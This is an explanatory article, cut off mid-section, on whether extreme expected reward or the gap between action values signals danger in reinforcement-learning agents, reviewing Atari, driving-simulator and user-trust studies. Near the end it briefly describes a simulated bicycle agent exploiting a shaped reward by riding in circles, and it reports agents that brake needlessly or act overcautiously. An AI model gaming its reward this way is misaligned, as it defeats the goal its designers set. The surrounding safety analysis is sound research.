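# Extreme expected reward as a sign of risky situations in autonomous systems

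## What reward, value and risk mean, and what a good warning sign must do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent might play a video game, move a robot arm or drive a car. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. People choose what earns reward. It might be points in a game, or metres of road covered by a car, with a large deduction for a collision. Training changes the agent over thousands or millions of steps so that it collects more reward.

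Many agents also learn to predict how much reward they will still receive. The prediction helps the agent learn and choose actions, but people can also read it while the agent is running, which makes it an appealing warning sign. A driving agent that suddenly predicts very little reward may be about to crash. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) proposed looking at situations where a very high or very low reward is within reach, because these "can correspond to risky states". Other researchers rely more on the difference between good and bad actions, or argue that danger needs its own measure. It is easy to settle this disagreement wrongly by confusing the reward that people specified, the agent's prediction of it, and the harm that actually occurs.

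### Reward, return and value

A state is the situation the agent is in. A policy is the rule by which the agent acts: for each state $s$, the policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each available action $a$. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step $t$ onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, which limits how far ahead a warning based on returns can give notice of danger. Rupprecht and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 for the agents they trained on Atari games, a standard research benchmark. At that setting, a penalty of 100 lowers the return by about 60 if it is ten steps away and by less than 8 if it is fifty steps away. With a factor of 0.99, the penalty fifty steps away would still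 lower the return by about 60.

The same state can lead to different returns, because both the agent and the world may behave randomly, so the useful quantity is an average. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$, or Q-value, is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, even if $\pi$ would have picked a different action, and then follows $\pi$. The state value is the average of the action values, each weighted by the probability that the policy picks that action.

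Both quantities depend on the policy. One can ask what the agent's own policy will earn from a state, or what the best possible policy would earn there. For the best policy, which the formulas mark with a star, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

A state's value under the best policy can be much higher than its value under the agent's own policy. Murphy uses the example of a corridor of three squares, where stepping off one end gives a reward of 1, stepping off the other gives nothing, and either step ends the run. Without discounting, the best policy has an expected return of 1 from every square because it always walks to the rewarded end. An agent that picks its direction by tossing a fair coin at each step has an expected return of 3/4 from the square next to the reward, 1/2 from the middle square and 1/4 from the far square, where it will probably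 miss the reward.

Values also have no natural zero. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.95, adding 1 to every reward adds 20 to the value of every state and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. So a negative value does not by itself indicate trouble. A value can only be called low relative to the values of other states that the same agent meets.

### The value and the agent's estimate of it

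Nobody can work out the true values for a car in traffic. What the agent has is a value estimate, and the network (or part of a network) that produces it is the critic. A common learning rule, temporal difference learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

The rule adds the discounted estimate for the next state to the reward that has just arrived, then moves the old estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards that sum. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 0 and the estimate for the next state is 8, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $\eta$ at 0.1, the sum is 7.2 and the old estimate drops to 9.72. Many thousands of such corrections can make an estimate quite good. A state that never comes up in training gets no corrections, so the critic's output there depends on how the network generalizes from the states that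 did come up.

Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent to drive a simulated car among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully, then searched for scenes in which the agent predicted a low return. The scenes included traffic lights and other cars, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When they moved the car to streets where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran people over. The search for low predicted returns had not revealed this danger.

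Their experiments also used two kinds of estimate. On most of the Atari games they used a form of Q-learning, which estimates action values under the best policy. Their driving agent was an actor-critic, whose critic estimates the value of the agent's own policy. A low Q-learning estimate means that no action looks good, whereas a low actor-critic estimate may mean only that the agent tends to choose badly in that state. People who talk about "low expected reward" seldom say which estimate they mean.

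### Three readings of extreme reward

The 2019 phrase "a very high or a very low reward can be achieved" does not specify which quantity is extreme. It most plainly refers to the state value, meaning that the expected return from that state onward is very high or very low. But it also fits a state where one action leads to a high return and another to a low one. The action gap, which is the highest action value in a state minus the lowest, measures that difference. Rupprecht and colleagues searched separately for low values, high values and large gaps, and the three searches may find different states.

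Reward is the number the car receives at a single step, such as the −100 on impact. It is almost useless as a warning because the car has already hit something by the time the −100 arrives.

The term "action gap" has more than one meaning. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines it as the value of the best action minus that of the second best. This definition suits the study of learning because it shows how easily an agent could confuse the two actions. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reports experiments in which the gap was central to how well agents performed when they acted on approximate values. The choice of definition matters a lot when assessing danger. Suppose a car can continue (value 10), slow down slightly (9.9) or swerve into oncoming traffic (−100). The gap is 0.1 if measured from best to second best, 110 from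 best to worst, and about 37 from best to average, which is another definition in use.

The aim is to measure criticality, which is how much the outcome depends on what the agent does in a given state. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with the video game Pong in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. A wrong movement of the paddle can lose the point when the ball is very close, but does no harm when the ball is far away, because there is time to correct it.

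### Risk, and a car with two actions

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Expected return also combines probabilities with sizes, which is why people hope it can stand in for risk, but it includes everything that raises or lowers reward, harmful or not. For example, a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected return. If the certain loss is a long wait at a level crossing and the unlikely one is a fatal crash, the two are not equally risky. Expected return also omits any harm that the designers left out of the reward.

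A failure is an outcome that people have defined as unacceptable, such as a collision or a lost life in a game. This is a cruder notion, and failures are easier to count.

In this example, a car faces four situations and can only continue or brake in each. The numbers are invented and represent true action values, assuming the best possible driving after the first action.

| State | Continue | Brake | Best action value | Action gap |
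|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Pedestrian stepping out | −100 | 8 | 8 | 108 |
| Unavoidable skid | −100 | −95 | −95 | 5 |
| Traffic jam | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

The four situations, ranked from lowest to highest best action value, are the skid, the traffic jam, the pedestrian and the clear road. An alarm triggered by low values flags the skid first, where braking can soften the crash but not prevent it, and then the traffic jam, where only time is at stake. The pedestrian's life depends on the next action, yet that situation's value is two points below the clear road's. A low-value alarm therefore flags states that are hopeless or merely slow, and it can miss one that is dangerous but still salvageable. A high-value alarm does no better, because the clear road has the highest value.

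The situations, ranked from largest to smallest action gap, are the pedestrian (108), the skid (5), the clear road (1) and the traffic jam (0). The pedestrian stands out, but the skid, where someone is certain to get hurt, now looks almost as ordinary as the clear road.

These rankings assume that the car will take the best available action. The value under the car's own policy also includes the effect of its mistakes. If the car fails to brake with probability $p$ when the pedestrian steps out, and drives perfectly afterwards, the state is worth $8 - 108p$. If it fails half the time, the state is worth −46, and a low-value alarm would work. At one failure in ten, the state is worth −2.8, which is still well above the traffic jam. The value drops below that of the jam only when the car fails to brake more than about one time in four. This threshold depends on the penalty the designers chose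 for hitting the pedestrian. With a penalty of −1,000, it would be about one time in thirty-six.

All of this also assumes that the critic's estimates are correct. A critic that has learned nothing about pedestrians might give this state the same estimates as the clear road, 10 and 9, so neither the value nor the gap would be unusual.

### Harm that the agent can still avoid

Vehicle regulation makes a distinction similar to the one between the pedestrian and the skid. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that drive themselves under limited conditions on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two models of a human driver for sorting traffic scenarios into preventable and unpreventable ones, and that the automated system is expected to avoid an accident in the preventable ones.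 A broader set of UN rules for fully autonomous driving sets a similar standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

Whether an accident is preventable, however, depends on when the question is asked. The skid is unavoidable once the tyres have lost their grip. Five seconds earlier, with ice in view, slowing down might have prevented it, and a measure of the action gap could have been large. A sign that appears only when the accident can no longer be prevented is too late for a supervisor who might take the wheel, though it could still be useful to a system that tightens the seat belts. The states a warning sign should flag therefore depend partly on who or what will act on it. Grushin and colleagues have in mind an analyst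 who goes through a recording of thousands or millions of steps after something went wrong, and a team that monitors several drones or trucks at once and cannot look at all of them.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Both users need to know how often the sign is right. Recall is the share of failures that the sign flagged beforehand. Precision is the share of flags that are followed by a failure. The base rate is the share of all states that are followed by a failure. "Followed" needs a time limit, say ten seconds. In a game that always ends with the player's death, every state eventually leads to a failure, so without a time limit any sign would have perfect precision.

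High recall alone proves little, because flagging every state catches every failure. A useful warning sign must catch more failures than the same number of flags placed at random. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 states lead to a failure, a base rate of 1%. Flagging 500 states at random will catch about 5 of the 100, so recall is 5%, the share of states flagged, and precision is 1%, the base rate. If 500 flags from a warning sign catch 47 of the 100, recall is 47% and precision is 9.4%, both more than nine times what random flagging would give. Grushin and colleagues report this recall for one agent in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, where 47% of the agent's losses fell in the 5% of moments that their method rated as having the least margin for error.

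When failures are rare, even a warning sign that does much better than chance can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 out of ten million states lead to a collision, a sign that flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the safe states produces about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in a thousand precedes a collision, though that is still about ninety times better than flagging states at random. Such a sign may be excellent for choosing which scenes to replay in a simulator overnight, but it is useless to a person who has to respond to each alarm.

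The base rate also explains why a result from a test set may not carry over to the road. If half the states in a test set led to a collision, that same sign would have a precision of 99%. Grushin and colleagues found that their measure of criticality was very low at most steps of ordinary play, and they collected extra samples of high scores to study them. Those samples are useful for learning what high scores mean, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how many false alarms an operator will face.

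Precision has a flaw too, because it counts a danger that the agent handled well as a false alarm. If the car brakes every time a pedestrian steps out, no collision follows, and every flag on that state counts against the sign. Grushin and colleagues avoid this by defining criticality as the drop in expected return when random actions replace the agent's choices for a set number of steps. For the car, one random choice between continuing and braking lowers the expected return by 54 when the pedestrian steps out, and by 0.5 on the clear road. Measuring this requires a simulator to replay the same moment many times with different actions. The result is still a drop in reward, so it misses anything the designers left out of the reward.

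## The argument that very high or very low expected reward marks danger

The critic estimates value at every step anyway, so using an unusually high or low value as a warning sign takes very little extra computation, whereas measuring criticality requires replays in a simulator. Under some conditions, there is also a good mathematical reason to trust this warning sign.

### Why an extreme value could mean danger

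Suppose a collision costs a driving agent $C$ and ends the run, and the rest of its rewards add up to something between 0 and $M$. Leave out discounting. If the agent will collide with probability $p$, the value of its state under its own policy lies between $-pC$ and $M - pC$. Rearranging gives limits on the probability of a collision:

$$-\frac{V}{C} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{M-V}{C}$$

If a collision carries a penalty of 100 and the agent can gain at most 10 from everything else, a value of −60 means that the probability of a collision is between 60% and 70%, and a value of 8 means that it is at most 2%. The larger the penalty is compared with the other rewards, the more closely the value tracks the probability of a collision. If the value is for the best possible policy, a low value means that even perfect driving would probably end in a collision. Rupprecht and colleagues describe such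 states as ones in which the agent "sees no good way out".

The lower limit is not a reliable sign of danger once the reward function also penalizes ordinary inconveniences. The traffic jam in the earlier example has a value of −20 but involves no danger.

The argument that high values mark danger is weaker. An agent that expects a large return has a lot to lose only if a wrong action would forfeit much of that return. On the clear road in the earlier example, the value is 10 and the wrong action reduces it by only 1. Big rewards do sometimes lie close to hazards. In the racing game Enduro, the agent scores by overtaking, which brings it near other cars. High values also reveal what the agent has learned to pursue. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that people who watch an agent at the peaks of its value estimates can check whether it performs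 as they expected, or whether the reward function needs fixing.

Searching for extreme values is attractive in practice because nobody has to list the hazards in advance. Developers usually test an agent on scenarios that someone had to think of. Rupprecht and colleagues point out that for a self-driving car it is nearly impossible to model every interaction with drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and weather, even in simulation. The search needs only the agent's own outputs, so it could in principle find a hazard that no one had considered.

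Rupprecht and colleagues make a modest claim about risk. They wrote that states with very high or very low reward within reach "can correspond" to risky ones, and the abstract kept those words when they presented the work in 2020 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The claim is true if even one such state is risky, so it would hold even if most of these states were harmless and most dangerous states had ordinary expected rewards. The paper is bolder elsewhere, where it lists a set of objectives for quantifying the danger of states among its contributions.

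### How the search works

Rupprecht and colleagues generated pictures of extreme-value states rather than waiting for them to come up in play. Researchers who study image classifiers often start from random noise and adjust the pixels to make some output of the network as high as possible. When Rupprecht and colleagues tried this on game-playing agents, they got patterns that produced the desired output but looked nothing like the game. So they first trained a second network, the generator, to draw frames that resemble real ones.

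They began by recording 10,000 frames while the agent played, with a random action about one time in ten for variety. The generator is a kind of variational autoencoder. One half, the encoder, compresses each frame into a description with 100 dimensions, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the frame from that description. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(s)$$

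- $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, with more weight on the pixels that most affect the agent's output. An ordinary autoencoder tends to lose the ball in Pong, because the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out costs almost nothing.
- $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the difference between the agent's outputs on the original frame and on the rebuilt one. It pushes the generator to draw frames to which the agent responds as it would to the real thing.
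- The KL term keeps the compressed descriptions close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a description drawn at random from that distribution also decodes into a plausible frame.

To check their generator, Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play while seeing only frames it had rebuilt. In Pong the agent scored 14, the same as with real frames, compared with −8 using an ordinary autoencoder. In Q*bert, however, the score fell from 64 to 31, so the generator was evidently losing something the agent needed, which makes its pictures of that game less reliable.

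The search runs in the latent space, the space of compressed descriptions. It starts from a random description, decodes it into a frame, feeds the frame to the agent and computes a target from the agent's output. Gradient descent then changes the description in small steps to improve the target, while a penalty keeps the description close to typical ones. The agent's network stays fixed, so the method works with different training algorithms.

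The table describes each target in words because the printed formulas do not all follow one sign convention. To do what the text describes, the low-value and single-action targets have to be minimized, and the high-value and mixed targets maximized. The third column applies each target to the four invented driving situations from the earlier example.

| Target | What the search looks for | Best match among the four situations | Examples from Atari games |
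|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | The best action has as low a value as possible | Unavoidable skid | Seaquest: out of oxygen. Kung Fu Master: no enemies |
| High value | The worst action has as high a value as possible | Clear road | Pong: scoring a point. Kung Fu Master: easy points |
| Mixed | The best and worst actions are as far apart as possible | Pedestrian stepping out | Name This Game: whether to refill air |
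| Single action, such as braking | That action has as high a value as possible | Clear road | Beamrider: moving left to avoid an enemy |

The high-value target conflicts with the argument that high values mean much to lose, because it favours states where even the worst action turns out well. Any state in which one wrong move is fatal therefore scores low. An alternative target in the paper's supplement adds up the values of all the actions, and it has the same drawback because one disastrous action lowers the sum. The sum is 19 for the clear road and −92 for the pedestrian.

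The low-value target has a subtlety too. To keep the search smooth, Rupprecht and colleagues replaced the highest action value with a weighted average that leans towards the high ones:

$$T^-(q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the value of action $i$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the average favors higher-valued actions. When the pedestrian steps out, the two action values are −100 and 8. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula gives 8, the value of braking. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it gives about −19, roughly the same as the value of the traffic jam, because the disastrous action pulls the average down. A search for low values with a small $\beta$ would therefore find some of the states where the outcome depends on the agent's next action. The paper does not report which $\beta$ it used.

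### Results in Atari games

Rupprecht and colleagues produced images for about 50 Atari games, and the low-value ones give evidence both for and against the argument. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, the search produced a submarine out of oxygen and close to losing the game. In Kung Fu Master, it produced a screen with no enemies, where the player is safe but has nothing to hit and so can't earn points. Without an explicit penalty for dying, death lowers the return only by cutting off future points, and an empty screen can have much the same effect.

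The high-value images mostly show success, such as shooting an enemy in Space Invaders. The mixed target came closest to what most people would call a critical moment. In Kung Fu Master, it produced a player with little health left and enemies on both sides, where the order of attack matters a lot. This fits the rival argument that large differences in expected reward between actions mark danger. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) had already defined critical states as those where acting randomly is much worse than acting optimally.

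The single-action target produced the most informative Atari result. For each action in Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which that action had the highest possible value. Many of these frames showed low or very low oxygen. That would be expected for moving up, the only sensible choice with an empty tank, but it happened for every other action too. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned how important it was to surface. When they then let it play several games, it died mainly of suffocation, not of collisions with enemies.

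The flaw became visible because low oxygen turned up in frames where the agent's value estimate was high. The low-value search had also found an out-of-oxygen frame in the same game, but that frame alone would have been reassuring, because it suggests that the estimate drops when the air runs out.

The agent's short horizon could be part of the explanation. At its discount factor of 0.95, points 100 steps away count for less than 1% of their full value. Even if the agent reads the oxygen gauge perfectly, the prospect of suffocating in 100 steps therefore barely lowers its expected reward.

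The pictures could also simply reflect the generator's training data. An agent that often suffocates will record many frames with low oxygen, and a generator trained on those frames will often draw low oxygen, whatever the target is. Comparing the search results with random images from the same generator would have settled this, but the paper does not include that comparison. The games confirm that the agent did suffocate, but they do not show how much the search helped to find this flaw. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found it by looking through the 10,000 recorded frames, though looking at a handful of generated images is much easier.

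### Results in the driving simulator

Rupprecht and colleagues built a 3D driving simulator and trained actor-critic agents in it. The first agent learned to drive as fast as possible without swerving or hitting pedestrians. Its input was eight consecutive frames with depth, a greyscale image and labels for objects such as cars and people. When the researchers searched for scenes that made this agent brake, moving cars and people appeared most prominently, as they should. But one of the three random samples shown is an empty road, which they read as a sign that the agent brakes needlessly. They note that inappropriate braking is a well-known problem in automated driving. They found this flaw by searching for scenes that triggered an action, not for scenes with high or low expected reward, and they do not report a test drive to confirm it.

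In the second experiment, the agent trained among careful pedestrians and later ran over distracted ones. The careful pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming, to imitate data from real streets, where people rarely run in front of cars. None of the 16 scenes the paper shows from the low-value search included an imminent collision with a person, so Rupprecht and colleagues inferred that the agent did not recognize the danger to pedestrians. They checked this by testing the agent with distracted pedestrians.

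This was a real prediction about a deadly flaw, and it came true. The reasoning behind it is less secure than the outcome, however, because a missing picture can have several causes:

- The critic may give an ordinary value to a scene with a person in front of the car. This is the explanation that Rupprecht and colleagues favour.
- The generator may be unable to draw such a scene. It learns from frames that the agent records, and if those came from the careful streets, hardly any would show a person in the car's path.
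- The sample may be too small. If one low-value scene in ten showed an imminent collision with a person, 16 random scenes would still miss all of them about 19% of the time.

One could distinguish the first explanation from the second by checking the critic's estimate for a frame from the streets with distracted pedestrians, with a person right in front of the car. Rupprecht and colleagues do not report this check, a collision rate, or a comparison with an agent trained among distracted pedestrians. Such an agent might also have hit people, because the task is harder.

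The experiment also weakens the claim that the method needs no list of hazards. The search itself used no list, but someone had to look at 16 pictures of cars and traffic lights and notice that none showed an endangered pedestrian. Only a person who already had pedestrians in mind would notice that. A hazard that nobody had thought of would also be missing from the pictures, and nobody would notice its absence.

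### Detecting risk and probing what the agent has learned

A risk detector raises an alarm when a situation is likely to lead to harm. A probe searches for situations that make the agent's outputs extreme, so that people can see what the agent responds to. The probe succeeded in the driving experiment, because the absence of pedestrians from the low-value scenes correctly suggested that the agent would hit them. As a detector, the same method failed, since an alarm triggered by low values would presumably not have gone off as the car approached a pedestrian.

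Rupprecht and colleagues confirmed two fatal flaws. They found the one in Seaquest because oxygen was low in frames with high action values, and the one in driving because a danger was missing from the low-value set. In neither case did a low value reveal the danger. Both findings concern errors in what the agent had learned, and they provide little evidence about whether a low estimate from a well-trained agent would be a good alarm. Rupprecht and colleagues did not measure recall or precision, so the question cannot be settled from their paper.

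A detector also has to deal with situations that can really happen. Rupprecht and colleagues showed that their driving scenes were new, since 73% of them differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of the pixels. But a new scene may still be impossible, and an impossible scene carries no risk, however low its value. Frost, Watkins and colleagues raised this point in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2021) and proposed a different way to reach unfamiliar states. They pause the agent partway through a run, let a second policy steer it somewhere new using only legal moves, and hand control back. Every state they show is therefore reachable, at least in the training environment.

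Frost and colleagues tested this by showing people videos of an agent in a small world of connected rooms, then asking them to predict how it would do when it started in a different room. Participants who had seen the detours did better on one of two tasks than those who had seen random runs or runs chosen for "critical states". This study defined critical states as those where the agent most strongly favored one action, so the result is not direct evidence against using extreme expected reward. But it illustrates a limit on any method that selects from ordinary runs. If a well-trained agent always takes the same route to the goal, clips from those runs can't show what it does elsewhere.

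*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) includes an example of the comparison that the Seaquest result lacks. Its second user study tested whether generated Atari images help non-experts identify a flawed agent, using images from the actual game as the baseline.

### What people learn from the highs and lows

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* presents states with extreme values to people. It defines a minimum as a state whose value is no higher than that of any state that can come next, and a maximum as one whose value is no lower. Comparing a state with its neighbours avoids the problem that values have no natural zero.

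*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* used three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. One agent played well. Another saw cars from so far away that it became overcautious, and a third was penalized so heavily for drowning that it never got across the river. The analysis covered 77 people, who watched short clips and judged how far each agent could get and how much help it needed. The study then compared these judgements with the agents' real performance, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

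| Clips shown | Mismatch on reaching advanced levels | Mismatch on needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Only maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Only minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half of each | 0.10 | 0.04 |

People who saw only low-value moments underestimated the good agent and tended to think all three agents failed equally. These moments make every agent look bad, so they are a poor basis for deciding which one is unsafe. Showing high-value moments as well corrected much of this misjudgment, which supports looking at both extremes, at least for judging an agent's overall ability.

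The agent with the drowning penalty also shows that a very low expected reward can be a misleading sign of danger. Its penalty for drowning was 10,000 instead of the usual 200. When it stood on the grass beside the river, it rated jumping in far below every other move, which reflected the size of the penalty people had chosen. In 2,000 test games it never drowned, but it lost 3,604 lives to cars, usually after setting out from that grass, and 2,396 by running out of moves.

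### Low value as a measured chance of success

Some recent work avoids the critic's errors by measuring value from outcomes. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) studies language models that learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a half-finished solution is then the probability that it will end in a correct answer. A low value therefore means a likely failure by definition, so the open question is whether one can recognize low-value states from the outside.

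Wang and Chen collected short phrases that appeared mostly in failed solutions and found that these could, to some extent, identify solutions likely to be wrong. For a small model on grade-school mathematics, the phrases were often self-corrections such as "let's recheck", after which the model usually kept repeating itself. Late in training, about 7% of solutions contained one of these phrases, each five word pieces long. Those solutions were correct 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest.

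These figures give rough estimates of precision and recall. About 57% of all solutions failed, compared with 76% of the flagged ones, so precision was about a third better than random flagging would give. But the flags caught only about 9% of all failures, while the same number of random flags would have caught 7%. Low-value states were real and recognizable in this experiment, but most failures happened without any of the phrases that marked them. Some individual phrases had much higher precision. For example, solutions containing "Let's recheck" were wrong about 94% of the time.

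Flagged states can also be checked against human judgement. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) presents a method that looks for the moments in a recording that matter most for predicting the return. The method gave high scores to states that people had marked as critical and low scores to the others. In one test world, the agent needs a key to finish the task, and opening a door without the key counts as less critical than opening it with the key. But the researchers chose the labels by intuition, so agreement with the labels does not show how many failures such a method would catch.

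Once an agent has made a fatal mistake, every later step also has a low value, so an alarm that flags low values does not single out the mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) therefore measures drops in value. It defines the value of a partly completed task as the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes from that point with its remaining budget of steps. If this probability goes from 70% to 65%, then to 10% and then to 0, the second step accounts for 55 of the 70 percentage points lost, even though the value is lowest at the end. The measurement requires an environment that can be restored exactly to any earlier point. When the environment has no randomness of its own, the drop at a step equals how much worse the chosen action was than the agent's average behaviour at that point, so the drop is already a comparison between actions.

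## The argument that the gap between actions is the better marker

Several research groups have argued that the action gap identifies the moments that matter. Most of them set out to teach agents, explain them to people or speed up their training, rather than to study safety.

### Spending advice where it matters

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used the gap to decide when one agent should advise another. A trained teacher watches a student play and can tell it the right move, but only a fixed number of times. The teacher rates the importance of each state the student meets:

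$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If every action leads to the same return, the importance is zero and advice would not help. Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, whose 1996 thesis used it to approximate a learner's confidence. They instead calculated importance from the action values of a fully trained teacher.

They tested the idea in Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. The teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Students tended to learn a little faster when the teacher saved its advice for important states instead of using it all at the start, but the difference was not statistically significant in two of the six pairings of teacher and student.

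Adding a second condition worked better in Pac-Man than going by importance alone. The student announced its next move, and the teacher stepped in only if the state was important and the move was wrong. A large gap means that a mistake would greatly reduce the expected reward, but the student may not be about to make one.

### Showing people the moments that matter

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the same formula to choose video clips of an agent to show people. Someone deciding whether to trust a self-driving car learns little from watching it sit in traffic for an hour. The program runs 50 games, keeps the five moments with the largest gaps and shows each in a 40-step clip. Participants watched clips of two Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They received a small bonus for picking the better agent.

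In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with these clips as with clips from the start of a run. That baseline was weak because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and some people mistook this for bad play. Compared with randomly chosen clips, the odds were 2.4 times as high, and the advantage was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the ratio was about 3, and there was an advantage for all three pairs.

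The largest gaps often come from near-identical situations, so Amir and Amir tried a version in which a new clip can replace only the most similar clip already chosen. For the two agents closest in ability, this raised the odds of a correct choice by a further factor of 4.2. In the second experiment, people chose better with the basic method than with random clips, but were no more confident in their choices.

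Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for example in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025). *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out a weakness that matters for safety. If two agents act alike in their most important states, their summaries can look much the same even when the agents differ greatly elsewhere.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang and colleagues compared the best action with the average one. A state is critical if

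$$\max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q_\pi(s,a) > t$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold that people choose. They proposed showing these states to future users, who could then refuse to deploy an agent or know when to take over from it.

Their first study used Pong and 72 participants. The researchers built sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one flaw: a wrong move, a harmless state wrongly included, or a critical state left out. Participants who saw a wrong move trusted the agent much less. The other two flaws did not significantly lower trust. This is a problem for any method that relies on people noticing what is missing, as the driving experiment of Rupprecht and colleagues did. Almost half of the participants who saw a flawless set still wanted to take control in a critical state that the agent could handle.

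The second study used 60 participants and two trained agents that steered a car past slower traffic. The agents crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Each participant saw either ten critical states per agent, ten random states or a one-minute recording. Only those who saw critical states chose to take control from the worse agent significantly more often than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favored the better agent, but not significantly. This group was also less likely than the others to take control from either agent in critical situations, so the worse agent gained some trust too.

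These experiments show that moments with large gaps help people compare agents. None of them measured how often a large gap came before a failure.

### The gap as a variance

A gap between two actions ignores all the others. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, took every action into account by splitting the variance of the return into two parts:

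$$\mathrm{Var}[G] = \mathrm{Var}_a[Q_\pi(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a]\big]$$

The first part is the uncertainty that the choice of action resolves. The second is the uncertainty that remains after the agent has picked its action, because the world and its later choices may be random. Karino and colleagues used the first part as their measure of importance, giving every action the same probability, whatever the agent would really do. For the pedestrian stepping out, with action values of −100 and 8, this variance is 54², or 2,916. For the clear road it is 0.25.

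They first tried this in a maze with a wall of cliffs down the middle, broken by a single gap. The variance was highest in the gap, where a step to either side is fatal. They then made the agent choose its best-known action 95% of the time in the 10% of states with the highest variance, and explore more freely elsewhere. The median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the critical frames were those where the paddle had to move at once or miss the ball. A later frame, where the paddle was certain to hit the ball, was not critical.

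Karino and colleagues relied on their own judgment that the flagged states made sense and did not run a user study. The speed-up in the maze is stronger evidence because it came from treating the flagged states differently from other states.

The three formulas can give very different results when there are many actions. Suppose a car can choose among 100 steering angles. In one state, 99 of them have a value of 10 and one, which sends the car into a wall, has a value of −100. In another state, nothing terrible can happen, but half the angles have a value of 10 and the other half have a value of 6.

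| Measure | One fatal angle | Fifty slightly worse angles |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 110 | 4 |
| Best minus average | 1.1 | 2 |
| Variance | about 120 | 4 |

Best minus average rates the second state as more critical, because the 99 good actions in the first keep its average close to the best. The variance ranks the two states correctly, but it also shrinks as the fatal action becomes a smaller share of the total. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) gives a similar example of a car on a straight, empty road. A sudden turn of the wheel would send the car into a wall, but the variance may be low because most other actions hardly affect the outcome.

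The gap between the best and worst actions has the opposite problem. A driver can turn into the wall at almost any moment, so the gap is large along the whole road and doesn't single out any part of it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make no sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one.

### Why the level of value can be arbitrary

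The strongest reason to prefer gaps to levels comes from research on reward design. Developers often add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

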